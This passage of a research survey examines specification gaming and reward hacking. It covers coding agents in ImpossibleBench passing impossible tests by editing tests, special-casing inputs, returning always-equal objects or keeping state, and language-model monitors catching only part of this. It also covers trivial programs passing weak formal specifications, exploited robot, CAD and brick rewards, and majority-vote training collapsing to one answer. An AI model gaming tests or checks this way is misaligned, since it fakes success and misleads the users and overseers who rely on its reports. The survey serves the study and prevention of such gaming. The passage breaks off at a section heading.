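Language-model agents now do much of what these tools attempted. Because they can write new code, they can more often produce the correct repair. They can also read the tests, which makes it easy to write code that works only for those tests.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents do this by making honest success impossible. They took short programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and real bugs in large projects from SWE-bench. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected result, so that a test might require f(2) = 5 when the task description implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, they added the false test next to the true one. Agents were told to follow the description, to stop and report faulty tests, and not to modify them, so any agent that passed had violated the instructions.

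OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, OpenAI's o3 passed 49% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 50%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. These 2025 models were given tasks that no honest solution could pass, so the rates don't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rates may also include some noise because a language model wrote the false tests. The researchers did discard SWE-bench tasks that the original solution could still pass.

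Zhong and colleagues identified four methods:

- The agent edits the tests. This accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.
- It writes a special case that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer.
- It returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison succeeds.
- It keeps a record of earlier calls, so that the same input can produce 4 the first time and 5 the second.

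GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their cheating on those tasks.

Prompt wording strongly affected how often the models cheated on the short problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks when instructed to implement the function and pass all tests. Under a strict prompt to stop and report faulty tests, its rate fell to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33%. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

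Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on SWE-bench to nearly zero, mostly because an agent can hardly match a false answer it has never seen. Hiding the tests also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but agents could still use the other three methods.

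Another remedy let agents end a task legitimately by requesting human intervention. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss on solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. By contrast, letting agents submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed raised the average rate across models from 33% to 38%.

Language models that monitored the agents caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks, where the code is more complex. Cheating rates measured with such monitors can therefore be too low. When the UK's AI Security Institute used a monitor in 2026 to look for rule-breaking in cybersecurity evaluations, it treated the counts as lower bounds.

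## Verified programs: specifications that any program satisfies

Tests check a program on a few inputs, so it can still fail on the others. In formal verification, a developer states in a precise language what the program must do, and a proof checker accepts the program only if a proof shows that it does so for every permitted input. The structural constraint is that the program provably meets its specification. A patch that works only for the tested inputs fails this check, but any program can pass if the specification requires too little.

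### Preconditions, postconditions and proofs

A specification usually has two parts. The precondition describes the inputs that the program must handle, and the postcondition describes how the output must relate to the input. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks, give the example of removing the element at position k from a list s, counting positions from 0. The precondition is that k is smaller than the length of s. The postcondition has three clauses:

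- The result is one element shorter than s.
- Every element before position k is the same as in s.
- Every element from position k onwards equals the element one place later in s.

For s = [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, only [1, 2, 4, 5] satisfies all three clauses. Without the third, [1, 2, 4, 4] would also pass.

Logicians write {P} C {Q} to mean that program C, run on any input that satisfies precondition P, gives an output that satisfies postcondition Q. *VerusEval* (2026) explains that this ensures the specification allows everything the program does, but that the specification may also allow wrong outputs.

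Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which turns a program and its specification into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver. Verus does the same for programs in Rust, a language for system software. Both often need hints, such as a property that stays true on every pass through a loop. In Lean, the programmer writes the proof steps and Lean checks them. These tools let users assume claims without proving them, so any fair test has to forbid this.

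### LC0033: sorting a list by emptying it

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and had language models write programs with proofs that satisfy them. The Lean task LC0033 should require a program that sorts a list of whole numbers and removes duplicates. A comment in the task gives an example, in which [5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123] becomes [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123]. For an input list l, the specification has two conditions:

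1. For every number x: x ∈ result ↔ (x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1).
2. The result is in ascending order.

In words, the first condition is that a number is in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. One model submitted a program that returns an empty list for every input, and Lean accepted its proof. Each part of the specification has the following value for that program:

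| Part of the specification | Value when the result is empty |
| --- | --- |
| x ∈ result | False for every x |
| result.count x = 1 | False for every x, because the count is 0 |
| x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1 | False for every x, whatever the input contains |
| The whole first condition | True, because both sides of ↔ are false |
| Ascending order | True, because no two elements are out of order |

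The error is that the count condition is on the right side of the ↔. A number missing from the result has a count of 0, so both sides are false and the equivalence holds even if the number is in the input. The specification therefore accepts any sorted selection of the input's numbers without repeats. The example input contains six different numbers, so 2⁶ = 64 outputs pass and only one is right. Requiring x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l and, separately, that no number occurs more than once would fix this. The empty list would then fail at x = 5, which is in the input but not in the result. GenProg's empty list passed a test that checked only order, but this specification accepts an empty list even though it also refers to the input's contents.

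Most of the effort in these tasks goes into the proof. Bursuc and colleagues found that models write programs easily but struggle to prove them correct. On most tasks, a model had five attempts and could change its program between them to make the proof easier. If the program just returns the empty list, Lean's automatic simplification completes nearly all of the proof, while a program that does the intended task needs proofs about sorting and duplicates.

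Whether the model cheated is debatable. The standard task gave models the formal specification without a description in ordinary language, and Bursuc and colleagues consider tasks with weak specifications valid, though different from the intended ones. They inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably rarer among all tasks than among the solved ones. In one weak task, the program should compute the convolution of two lists, a standard operation in signal processing, but the specification constrains only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of the right length would pass.

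Hardware engineers ran into this problem long before language models. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an estimate by Beer and colleagues that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. For example, "every request receives a reply" is true of a chip that never makes a request. One way to detect this is to replace part of the specification, such as "receives a reply", with other conditions. If no replacement changes the verdict, that part does not constrain the design.

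### Reinforcement learning on weak specifications

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 618 Dafny tasks from the vericoding benchmark and evaluated it on 265 others. A program scored 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Programs that changed the specification or disabled the verifier also scored 0.

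The average reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Given the scoring rule, 53% to 58% of the programs must have passed verification at that point. Tan read model outputs logged throughout training for five held-out tasks to find out how the programs passed.

In one task, about packing cowbells, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's program returned 0 for every input. In another, about the usable area of a farm, the postcondition required the result to equal the value of a helper function included in the task, which computed ab − a − b + 1. The model's program called that function. Both programs defeat Tan's purpose, which was to teach the model to work out solutions, but only the farm program would serve a user well, because it gives the right answer.

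Tan also observed the model converging on short templates that built but did not always verify, and links this to the partial credit. The training method, GRPO, probably strengthened the effect. It samples several programs for each task, eight in this case, and in its standard form scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one program builds and the other seven get no reward, the first scores (0.1 − 0.0125) / 0.033, or about 2.6. It would also score about 2.6 if it verified and the others got no reward. So on a task the model cannot yet solve, a program that only builds gets the same score as a full proof would.

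Five tasks are too few to estimate how often the model exploited weak specifications, and Tan gives no overall rate. The thesis defines a hack rate as the share of verified programs that alter the specification or use a forbidden bypass. The cowbell program does neither, so it would count as a success under this measure.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark for difficulty, faithfulness to the description and how much of the solution they leaked. Only 1,149 passed the filter, including 196 of the 677 from the source that supplied the original training tasks. In a new run on the filtered tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The lower reward does not show how much of the earlier reward came from hacking, because the filter also removed easy tasks. A larger model that received the verifier's error messages did better, solving 5.4%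 of the held-out tasks within four attempts before training and 31.1% by the end.

### Rewards for models that write specifications

When a model writes both the program and its specification, weakening the specification is an easy way to pass verification. In Dafny, any output satisfies the postcondition "ensures true". The precondition "requires false" rules out every input, which leaves the verifier nothing to prove.

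*VeriContest* (2026) describes a milder case in which two models had to write a program, a specification and a proof. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct binary search but proved only that the result contains two elements. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification, but Verus rejected its proof. A reward for verification alone would favor Claude's answer, even though it failed the benchmark's separate tests of the specification.

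In general, a vacuous specification is certain to earn a verification reward, while a meaningful one earns it only if the proof succeeds. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) saw the effect of this in *Re:Form*, where they trained models to add specifications to finished Dafny programs. When they rewarded only correct syntax and verification, the share of outputs that verified rose considerably. But the share of specifications at least as strong as a reference kept falling, because the models left out clauses they could not prove.

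The remedy was an extra reward for matching or exceeding the reference specification. A specification receives it only if Dafny proves that the new precondition permits every input the reference permits and that, for those inputs, the new postcondition implies the reference postcondition. In the ablation, adding this reward stopped the decline in quality and slightly lowered the verification rate. On programs unlike the training data, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with the full method had a verification rate of 14.0%, compared with 8.3% after supervised fine-tuning alone. The share of specifications at least as strong as the reference rose from 4.7% to 7.7%.

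The reward stops increasing once a specification matches the reference, but a language model wrote the references, and they can be weak. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches a list for a name. The reference guarantees that the name is present if the program reports finding it, but a program that never reports a match would also satisfy this. A model trained with a reward like that of Yan and colleagues added only the requirement that the program report the name if it is the first item in the list. The specification earned full credit, although it still allowed the program to miss a name further down.

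SpecRL instead measures how many wrong outputs a specification rejects. Before training, the system runs each program on sample inputs, and a language model proposes wrong outputs for the same inputs. For a program that finds the largest number in a list and returns −1 for an empty list, the tests include 14, 100 and 3 as wrong answers for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for the empty list. A specification scores 0.20 if it compiles, plus 0.30 if the program verifies, plus up to 0.50 in proportion to how many wrong outputs it rejects.

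| Specification | Wrong outputs rejected | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any meaningful specification that compiles but fails verification | Not tested | 0.20 |
| "ensures true" | 0 of 4 | 0.50 before the penalty described below |
| For non-empty lists, the result is at least as large as every element | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
| The result is also an element of the list | 3 of 4 | 0.875 |
| The result is also −1 for an empty list | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

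Even with this finer reward, a vacuous specification that verifies receives more than a meaningful one that fails. If an ideal specification verifies with probability p, it receives 0.20 + 0.80p on average, which exceeds the vacuous specification's 0.50 only when p is above 37.5%. On the most demanding benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model verified only 10.4% of the time even after training. Huang and colleagues therefore give a reward of 0 to specifications that contain trivial conditions such as "ensures true".

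They tested the parts of the reward separately on a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Outputs that verify | Wrong outputs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.7% | 17.8% |
| Full SpecRL reward | 4.4% | 22.2% |
| Without the wrong-output tests | Below 4.4% | 19.1% |
| Without the verification reward | Below 1.7% | 29.4% |

Removing the verification reward led to the opposite shortcut of writing specifications that reject many wrong outputs but that the program cannot be proved to meet. The extreme case would be the postcondition "false", which rejects every output, right or wrong.

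With the 7-billion-parameter model, SpecRL's specifications rejected 24.3% of wrong outputs, compared with 17.6% for the reference-based reward and 18.2% for fine-tuning alone. SpecRL has an advantage on this measure because it trains on it. But it also beat the reference-based reward on the measure that reward optimizes, with 5.9% of its specifications at least as strong as the reference, against 3.0%.

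### How often models write faulty specifications

The Verina benchmark measures how well models turn plain-language descriptions into specifications. It checks whether each specification excludes wrong behaviour and whether it permits all correct behaviour. Ye and colleagues call the first property soundness, while Huang and colleagues call it completeness. OpenAI's o3, the best model when the benchmark appeared, met both standards in 52.3% of tasks on the first attempt and wrote correct code in 72.6%.

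These scores were probably too high. *VeriScale* (2026) added stricter tests to Verina and evaluated newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The stricter tests lowered specification scores by about 24% in relative terms, but code scores by only about 11%.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) shows how many weak specifications pass when the tests contain only correct examples. Its tests of wrong behaviour come from Codeforces, a programming contest site where participants try to break each other's solutions.

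| Model | Pass rate with correct examples only | Pass rate with wrong behaviour added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 51% |

About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted every correct example also accepted an incorrect one. The share was 14% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### The gap that a perfect checker leaves

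Even if a proof checker never makes a mistake and nobody can bypass it, it guarantees only that a verified program meets its specification. The specification may still differ from what the designer wanted, and a proof about the program cannot correct that.

Testing a specification requires another standard of correctness, which can also be wrong. SpecRL uses the existing program as its standard, so if the program has a bug, the highest-scoring specification describes the bug. Models sometimes specify the intended behavior instead. Yan and colleagues gave their model six programs with typical bugs, and in three cases Dafny rejected the program because it did not meet the intended conditions in the model's specification.

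Verina relies on reference specifications, and at least two of its authors reviewed each task. Even so, *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports defects in 16 of Verina's 189 specifications and in 18 of the 161 in CLEVER, the benchmark from which LC0033 came. Specifications can also be too strict. In *WybeCoder* (2026), an agent could either write a verified program or prove that no program could meet the specification, and most models proved that 12 specifications were impossible to meet.

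Automatic tests found all 18 defects in CLEVER and 13 of the 16 in Verina within a day on a laptop. One test looks for inputs for which a specification allows more than one output. LC0033 would fail it because it permits 64 outputs for the example list. However, some tasks have several right answers, such as finding any one of the shortest routes between two places. The test also misses a specification that allows only one output for each input but the wrong one, as would happen if the farm's area formula had a wrong sign.

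## Robots and 3D models: geometric rewards met by flipped blocks and plain cubes

In robotics and 3D modelling, a reward is often a short geometric formula, such as the height of a block or the overlap between two solids. The designer uses the formula in place of a goal that is harder to define, such as "stacked on top" or "a usable part". Results the designer didn't want can still satisfy the formula, just as an empty list satisfied the sorting specification.

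### The flipped block

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another one. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. With a reward only for a finished stack, the agent learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore added rewards for partial progress. In one version, the agent received the following reward at every step:

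| State of the bricks | Reward per step |
| --- | --- |
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| First brick stacked on the second | 1 |

The height condition is meant to detect a successful grasp, since a brick should be that high only if the arm is holding it. That depends on which point of the brick the program measures. While designing the rewards, Popov and colleagues used the wrong point in one version, and the agent earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

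In *Specification gaming*, a 2020 article from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues describe the reward slightly differently, as the height of the brick's bottom face while the arm is not touching the brick. Turning the brick upside down puts that face on top. Neither account gives figures for the flip.

A hypothetical example shows why flipping a brick can earn more reward than stacking it. Suppose each brick is 2 cm high, the reward at each step is the height of the bottom face in centimetres, and the agent gets nothing until it lets go.

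| Final position | Steps needed | Height of bottom face | Total reward over 150 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flipped, on the table | 20 | 2 cm | 260 |
| Stacked upright | 60 | 2 cm | 180 |
| Stacked upside down | 70 | 4 cm | 320 |

The flip beats the intended stack because it is faster, but stacking the brick upside down would be better still. A commenter on *Specification gaming* suggested that the robot didn't do this because it might have taken too much effort compared with the flip. This is plausible, since an arm can tip a brick over by accident, but to stack it upside down the arm must grasp it, turn it and place it accurately. If the reward had a fixed threshold, as in the first table, the extra height would also have earned nothing. A real arm could do the flip too, because it doesn't rely on a simulation error, unlike the frictionless hinges in mechanical design.

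Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification, in which the first brick's top face must be above its bottom face and its bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick. They add that designers can easily miss one of these criteria. Popov and colleagues' test for a finished stack requires the centre of the first brick to be inside a small box above the second. It doesn't check the first brick's orientation or whether the gripper has let go, so a brick held in the right place would pass.

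Popov and colleagues report two other failures. In one, the agent learned a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. In the other, it kept holding the brick because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. With the rewards in the first table, a six-step gap between the two would lose the agent 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 in reward, and two steps with a finished stack would make up for it. Holding on is therefore a poor choice over a whole attempt, but an agent that has never finished a stack has experienced only the loss.

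One remedy was to start each attempt at a random point in a successful attempt by a controller that could already do the task. Rewarding only the finished stack was then enough, and every training run succeeded within a million steps. This left no grasping reward to exploit, but the method needs a human demonstrator or a trained controller.

### Safety limits met by inactivity

An agent that must avoid harm can often comply by doing nothing. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) tested for this kind of trade-off in scenarios built on the video game Doom. In Remedy Rush, one of these scenarios, the agent earns 1 to 6 points for each health item it walks over, and each harmful item adds 1 to its safety cost. The hardest level begins with 80 harmful items and only 10 of the smallest health items, and the lights go out periodically.

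The table compares three training methods on that level. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and P3O is a variant designed to keep costs below a limit. In the last column, one unit of cost is assumed to cancel one point.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Reward minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, ignoring costs | 53.16 | 68.27 | −15.11 |
| PPO, with costs subtracted from the reward | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
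| P3O | 14.29 | 4.19 | 10.10 |

The agent in the middle row picked up almost nothing of either kind. Tomilin and colleagues don't describe its movements, but it can hardly have moved far in a field full of items. Inactivity was better than careless collecting but much worse than careful collecting, so the penalty did not make inactivity the best policy. The agent had settled on a poor solution before learning to tell the items apart while moving.

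On the easiest level, Tomilin and colleagues mapped where another agent went during training. It first collected items recklessly, then brought its costs under the limit by restricting its movements, and finally learned to collect many items safely. With the same total amount of training, practice on easier levels raised that agent's reward on the hardest level from 6.65 to 18.82, while its cost rose from 3.89 to 4.90.

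Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, explain how an algorithm that must eliminate all violations can get stuck in this way. In their example, the agent can enter a room where one action is safe and earns a reward, and another is unsafe. An untrained agent often takes the unsafe action, so the fastest way to reduce violations is to stay out. If every update reduces violations as fast as possible, the probability of entering can never rise. An agent that initially enters half the time can therefore never earn more than half of the best possible reward.

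The new algorithm requires only a fixed share of the greatest possible reduction at each update, 75% in the main experiments, which leaves room to improve the reward. C-TRPO, the algorithm it was compared with, ignores the reward whenever its policy breaks the limit. In a test with a simulated hopping robot and a speed limit, neither method broke the limit, but C-TRPO earned an average reward of 4.2 and the new algorithm earned 860. A robot that fell over immediately would also stay below the limit, so C-TRPO's low reward does not show that its robot stood still.

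On harder tasks, the new algorithm gave up some safety. When a robot had to reach goals among hazards, the algorithm completed 68% of attempts without a violation, compared with 88% for C-TRPO, whose average reward was negative.

### CAD programs and the plain cube

Engineers use computer-aided design (CAD) to describe parts as a series of operations, such as drawing a circle and cutting a hole. Researchers train language models to write CAD programs from a picture or a description. A program that crashes is useless, so the training usually rewards programs that run.

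Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ConCAD*, warn that rewarding execution alone easily drives a model towards trivial shapes such as a cube. Their own system starts from a model trained on example programs and continues with GRPO, the method that scores each output against others for the same task. The reward is

R = 0.1 R_exec + 0.3 R_con + 1.0 R_iou.

- R_exec is 1 if the program runs and produces a solid with a volume above zero, and 0 otherwise.
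- R_con is the share of design relations in the reference program, such as mirrored features and proportions, that a text search also finds in the new program. The program does not have to run.
- R_iou is the volume that the new and reference solids share, divided by the volume they cover together. The calculation first centres both solids, scales them to a standard size and tries several orientations. It is 0 if the program fails.

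Any cube satisfies R_exec. A program with the right commands can satisfy R_con even if it crashes on its last line. A solid of the right shape satisfies R_iou even if it is ten times too large, but that tolerance is reasonable here because a single picture doesn't show a part's size.

In a hypothetical example, the target is a cube with a square hole through the middle that removes a tenth of its volume. After scaling, a plain cube has about 0.82 overlap with the target. Without R_con, the plain cube earns 0.1 + 0.82 = 0.92. A perfect program earns 1.1 if it runs, so if cutting the hole makes it crash with probability p, it earns 1.1(1 − p) on average. The plain cube is the better choice when p is above about 17%. With a reward for execution alone, the plain cube is better at any p above zero.

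With R_con, including the hole is worth a higher risk of crashing. If the plain cube matches half of the reference relations, it gets another 0.15, while the program with the hole gets 0.3 even when it crashes. The cube then has the higher expected reward only when the crash probability p is above about 30%.

Zhai and colleagues tested combinations of rewards on DeepCAD, a standard dataset. The table's last column gives the share of geometric relations, such as parallel faces and common axes, that the finished solids preserve.

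| Rewards used after supervised training | Failed programs | Overlap | Relations preserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 0.717 | 0.903 |
| Execution and overlap | 1% | 0.700 | 0.897 |
| Execution and code relations | 1% | 0.654 | 0.908 |
| Execution, overlap and relations measured on the solid | 2% | 0.702 | 0.910 |
| Execution, overlap and code relations (ConCAD) | 0% | 0.734 | 0.913 |

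None of these combinations rewards execution alone, so the collapse to a cube is an assertion, not a measured result. It might also have been slow to appear on this dataset. The model's programs already ran 99% of the time before reinforcement learning, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of outputs that all receive the same reward. If failures are independent, all four programs would run in 96% of groups (0.99⁴). The pressure toward a cube would be greater on Zero2CAD, a harder dataset where 23% of programs failed, because all four would run in only about 35% of groups.

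The ablations support combining overlap with code relations, but the differences are small and the results include no measure of variation between training runs. Rewarding code relations without overlap gave the worst shapes. Raising R_con's weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the share of relations preserved in the solids from 0.919 to 0.899, which one might expect if the model was matching the text of the reference program more than its geometry.

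The measure of relations also has a weakness, because it covers only programs that run. The original language model, before any CAD training, failed 98% of the time and had an overlap of 0.160, but it scored 0.850 for relations, higher than the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 0.798.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the poor result for execution and overlap to sparse feedback. Overlap rewards don't seem to have this problem in general. In *CADENA* (2026), a reward for overlap alone improved on supervised training in all three datasets tested. On the dataset with the most failures, overlap rose from 0.847 to 0.914 and the share of invalid programs fell from 11.7% to 0.9%.

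*From Intent to Execution* (2025) and *CME-CAD* (2025) instead multiply the geometric score by the result of the execution check, so a program earns nothing just for running. For the cube with a hole, multiplying overlap by execution would raise the threshold only from 17% to 18%, since nearly all of the plain cube's reward comes from its overlap.

*CAD-Coder* (2025) bases its geometric reward on the Chamfer distance, which measures how far apart the surfaces of two shapes are, and adds a reward for the required text format. The geometric reward is 0 if the program fails or the distance exceeds 0.5, and otherwise rises linearly to 1 as the distance approaches zero. A distance of 0.1 would earn about 0.80, so rough approximations can still score fairly well.

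*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a CAD experiment that rewarded working programs according to how well a picture of the shape matched the description. Its examples of successful outputs are simple cylinders and boxes. This could equally be because the descriptions asked for simple shapes or because the model drifted towards easy ones.

*Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) describes a collapse in a neighbouring task, where models wrote shorter and shorter drawing programs until the output became unusable. In another case, a model wrote the user's request as text inside the picture, which raised the measured similarity between the two. The remedies were to remove such text before scoring and to add a large language model as a second judge.

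### Brick structures that hold together

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation*, trained a language model to build shapes from Lego-like bricks. The model receives the target as a list of occupied cells in a 20 × 20 × 20 grid and writes a list of bricks with their positions. After supervised training, its structures resembled the targets, with an average overlap of 0.813, but every one contained bricks that occupied the same space. Reinforcement learning then used the sum of four rewards:

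| Reward | Formula | Condition | A simple output that satisfies it alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision (−10 to 0) | −2 for each cell with more than one brick | None | A single brick |
| Shape (0 to 5) | 5 × overlap with the target | None | The target filled with loose or overlapping bricks |
| Interlocking (0 to 3) | 3 × share of bricks above the ground layer that rest on at least two others | No collisions, and all bricks inside the grid | One brick laid across two others |
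| Connectivity (0 to 2) | 2 × share of occupied cells in the main piece standing on the ground | No collisions, and all bricks inside the grid | A single brick on the ground |

Three bricks, with one laid across the other two, earn full marks for everything except shape, for a total reward of just over 5. Before reinforcement learning, the model could average only about 2.1, because its shape reward was about 4.1 and every structure lost at least 2 for collisions. Building the tiny bridge would therefore have greatly increased its reward. But the trained model's average scores correspond to a reward of about 8.6, mostly because its structures also match the target. The shape reward fell early in training and then recovered, and Xu and colleagues interpret the fall as a search for sounder ways to build the same shapes.

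They put no condition on the shape reward so that the model could learn from imperfect structures, and relied on the collision penalty to discourage overlapping bricks. They then repeated the training without some of the rewards to measure what each one added.

| Rewards used | Structures without collisions | Overlap with target | Connectivity | Interlocking | Average number of bricks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
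| All four | 99% | 0.907 | 0.97 | 0.722 | 217 |
| Without collision | 72% | 0.897 | 0.91 | 0.734 | 247 |
| Without connectivity | 93% | 0.919 | 0.73 | 0.709 | 230 |
| Without connectivity and interlocking | 96% | 0.978 | 0.46 | 0.069 | 387 |

In the last row, the model took a shortcut by filling the target with many small 1 × 1 bricks, which matched the shape best but produced the weakest structure. Unlike with the CAD cube, the researchers measured this degeneration. That solution would earn at most about 6.0 under all four rewards, so the additional rewards make the interlocked structures preferable.

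Removing the collision penalty did less damage than one might expect, probably because a single collision still forfeits up to 5 points for interlocking and connectivity. Further collisions carry no extra penalty, however, and the average number of cells with collisions rose from 0.05 to 14.5.

The effect of the connectivity reward depends on what counts as a connection. Xu and colleagues say they compute connectivity from the occupied cells or from a graph of which bricks support each other. Neighbouring columns of 1 × 1 bricks touch but do not hold together, so they would be one piece if adjacent cells count as connected, but separate pieces in the graph. The last row has a connectivity of 0.46 despite a nearly perfect shape, which suggests that they used the graph.

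Even with all four rewards, only 49% of the structures passed a yes/no connectivity test, although on average 97% of their cells belonged to the main piece. The reward gives partial credit, so a small loose piece lowers it only slightly. In a structure of 500 cells that matches its target, leaving 5 cells detached lowers the reward by 2 × 5/500 = 0.02 points. Deleting them reduces the shape reward by 5 × 5/500 = 0.05 points. Unless the model attaches the piece, it gets a higher reward by leaving it floating than by deleting it.

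## Agreement rewards: language models that give every question the same answer

The CAD and brick rewards compared each output with a known target. Many questions have no answer key, so researchers also train language models by rewarding agreement. The model answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. The constraint requires the answers to agree, but its purpose is to make them correct. Like cycle consistency in image translation, this check needs no correct examples. A model can always pass it by giving the same answer to every question.

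Agreement is still useful evidence, because correct answers tend to recur while mistakes vary. In 2025, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues based a training method on it, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL):

1. The model produces several rollouts for a question, each with some reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program takes the most common final answer as the label. This is a majority vote, although the winner may have less than half of the votes.
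3. Each rollout gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded rollouts more likely, and the next vote uses the updated model.

The label changes as the model changes, unlike an answer key. The reasoning affects the reward only through the final answer.

### How GRPO uses the votes

Researchers often run this training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train the Dafny and CAD models in the previous sections. GRPO gives each rollout a score called the advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that GRPO compares rollouts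 within a group, so it doesn't need the second network that PPO, an older algorithm, commonly uses to estimate the expected reward. That network is about as large as the model itself.

In an invented example, the correct answer to a question is 12. Of eight rollouts, five answer 0 and three answer 12. The majority vote is 0, so the rewards average 5/8 = 0.625, with a standard deviation of 0.484.

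| Rollouts | Reward from the vote | Advantage | Reward from an answer key | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five that answer 0 | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Three that answer 12 | 0 | −1.29 | 1 | +1.29 |

On this question, the vote produces exactly the opposite of the correct update. If seven of the eight rollouts later answer 0, the one that still gives the correct answer, 12, gets an advantage of −2.65, so the penalty on each correct rollout grows as correct rollouts become rarer.

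Once all eight rollouts answer 0, the advantages are zero and this question no longer updates the model. An answer key would not help then, since all eight would score 0. But if one rollout answered 12 again, an answer key would give it an advantage of +2.65, while the vote would give it −2.65.

### The collapse proposition

In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state this as a general result. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model answers question x with y, and let y* be the answer with the highest probability. If the most common answer in each sample earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, training makes π(y*|x) converge to 1. If y* is wrong, the model eventually gives that wrong answer every time and earns full reward for it.

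A feedback loop causes this. In a large sample, the most probable answer is almost always the most common one, so each update makes it more probable. In a small sample, a less probable answer can win by luck. If two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the less probable one wins a vote among nine rollouts 38% of the time, and a few such wins could make it the dominant answer.

Zhang and colleagues' objective includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, which keeps the probability of y* below 1. If y* starts at 60% and always earns the reward, a penalty weight of 0.5 would stop it at about 92%. At a weight of 0.001, the probability would be almost 1.

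The proposition also explains why agreement rewards often help at first. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the leading answer always has 60% of the rollouts, and the correct answer leads on 70% of questions. Average accuracy starts at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%, and it reaches 70% when every leading answer has 100% of the rollouts. On this account it can't rise any further, because the model then always answers the other 30% of questions wrong.

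The proposition treats each question separately, so it predicts one fixed answer per question, and that answer can differ between questions. But all questions share the model's parameters, so a single change that makes the model write 0 regardless of the question would produce full agreement on every question. Zhang and colleagues mention answering 0 to all mathematics problems as a way to exploit majority voting.

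In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how far agreement can exceed accuracy. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, once rewarding answers that matched the majority vote and once rewarding correct answers. With majority-vote rewards, the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer rose much faster than with correct-answer rewards and soon reached its limit. Accuracy then levelled off at around step 125.

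In their main results, majority voting raised the model's accuracy on these problems from 7.5% to 22.1%, while training on the correct answers raised it to 62.7%. The 62.7% is an upper bound rather than a measure of general skill, because the model trained on the test answers. Majority voting still nearly tripled accuracy, so the model's progress stalled in this run but its accuracy did not collapse.

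### Calculating 68.4 grams and answering 0

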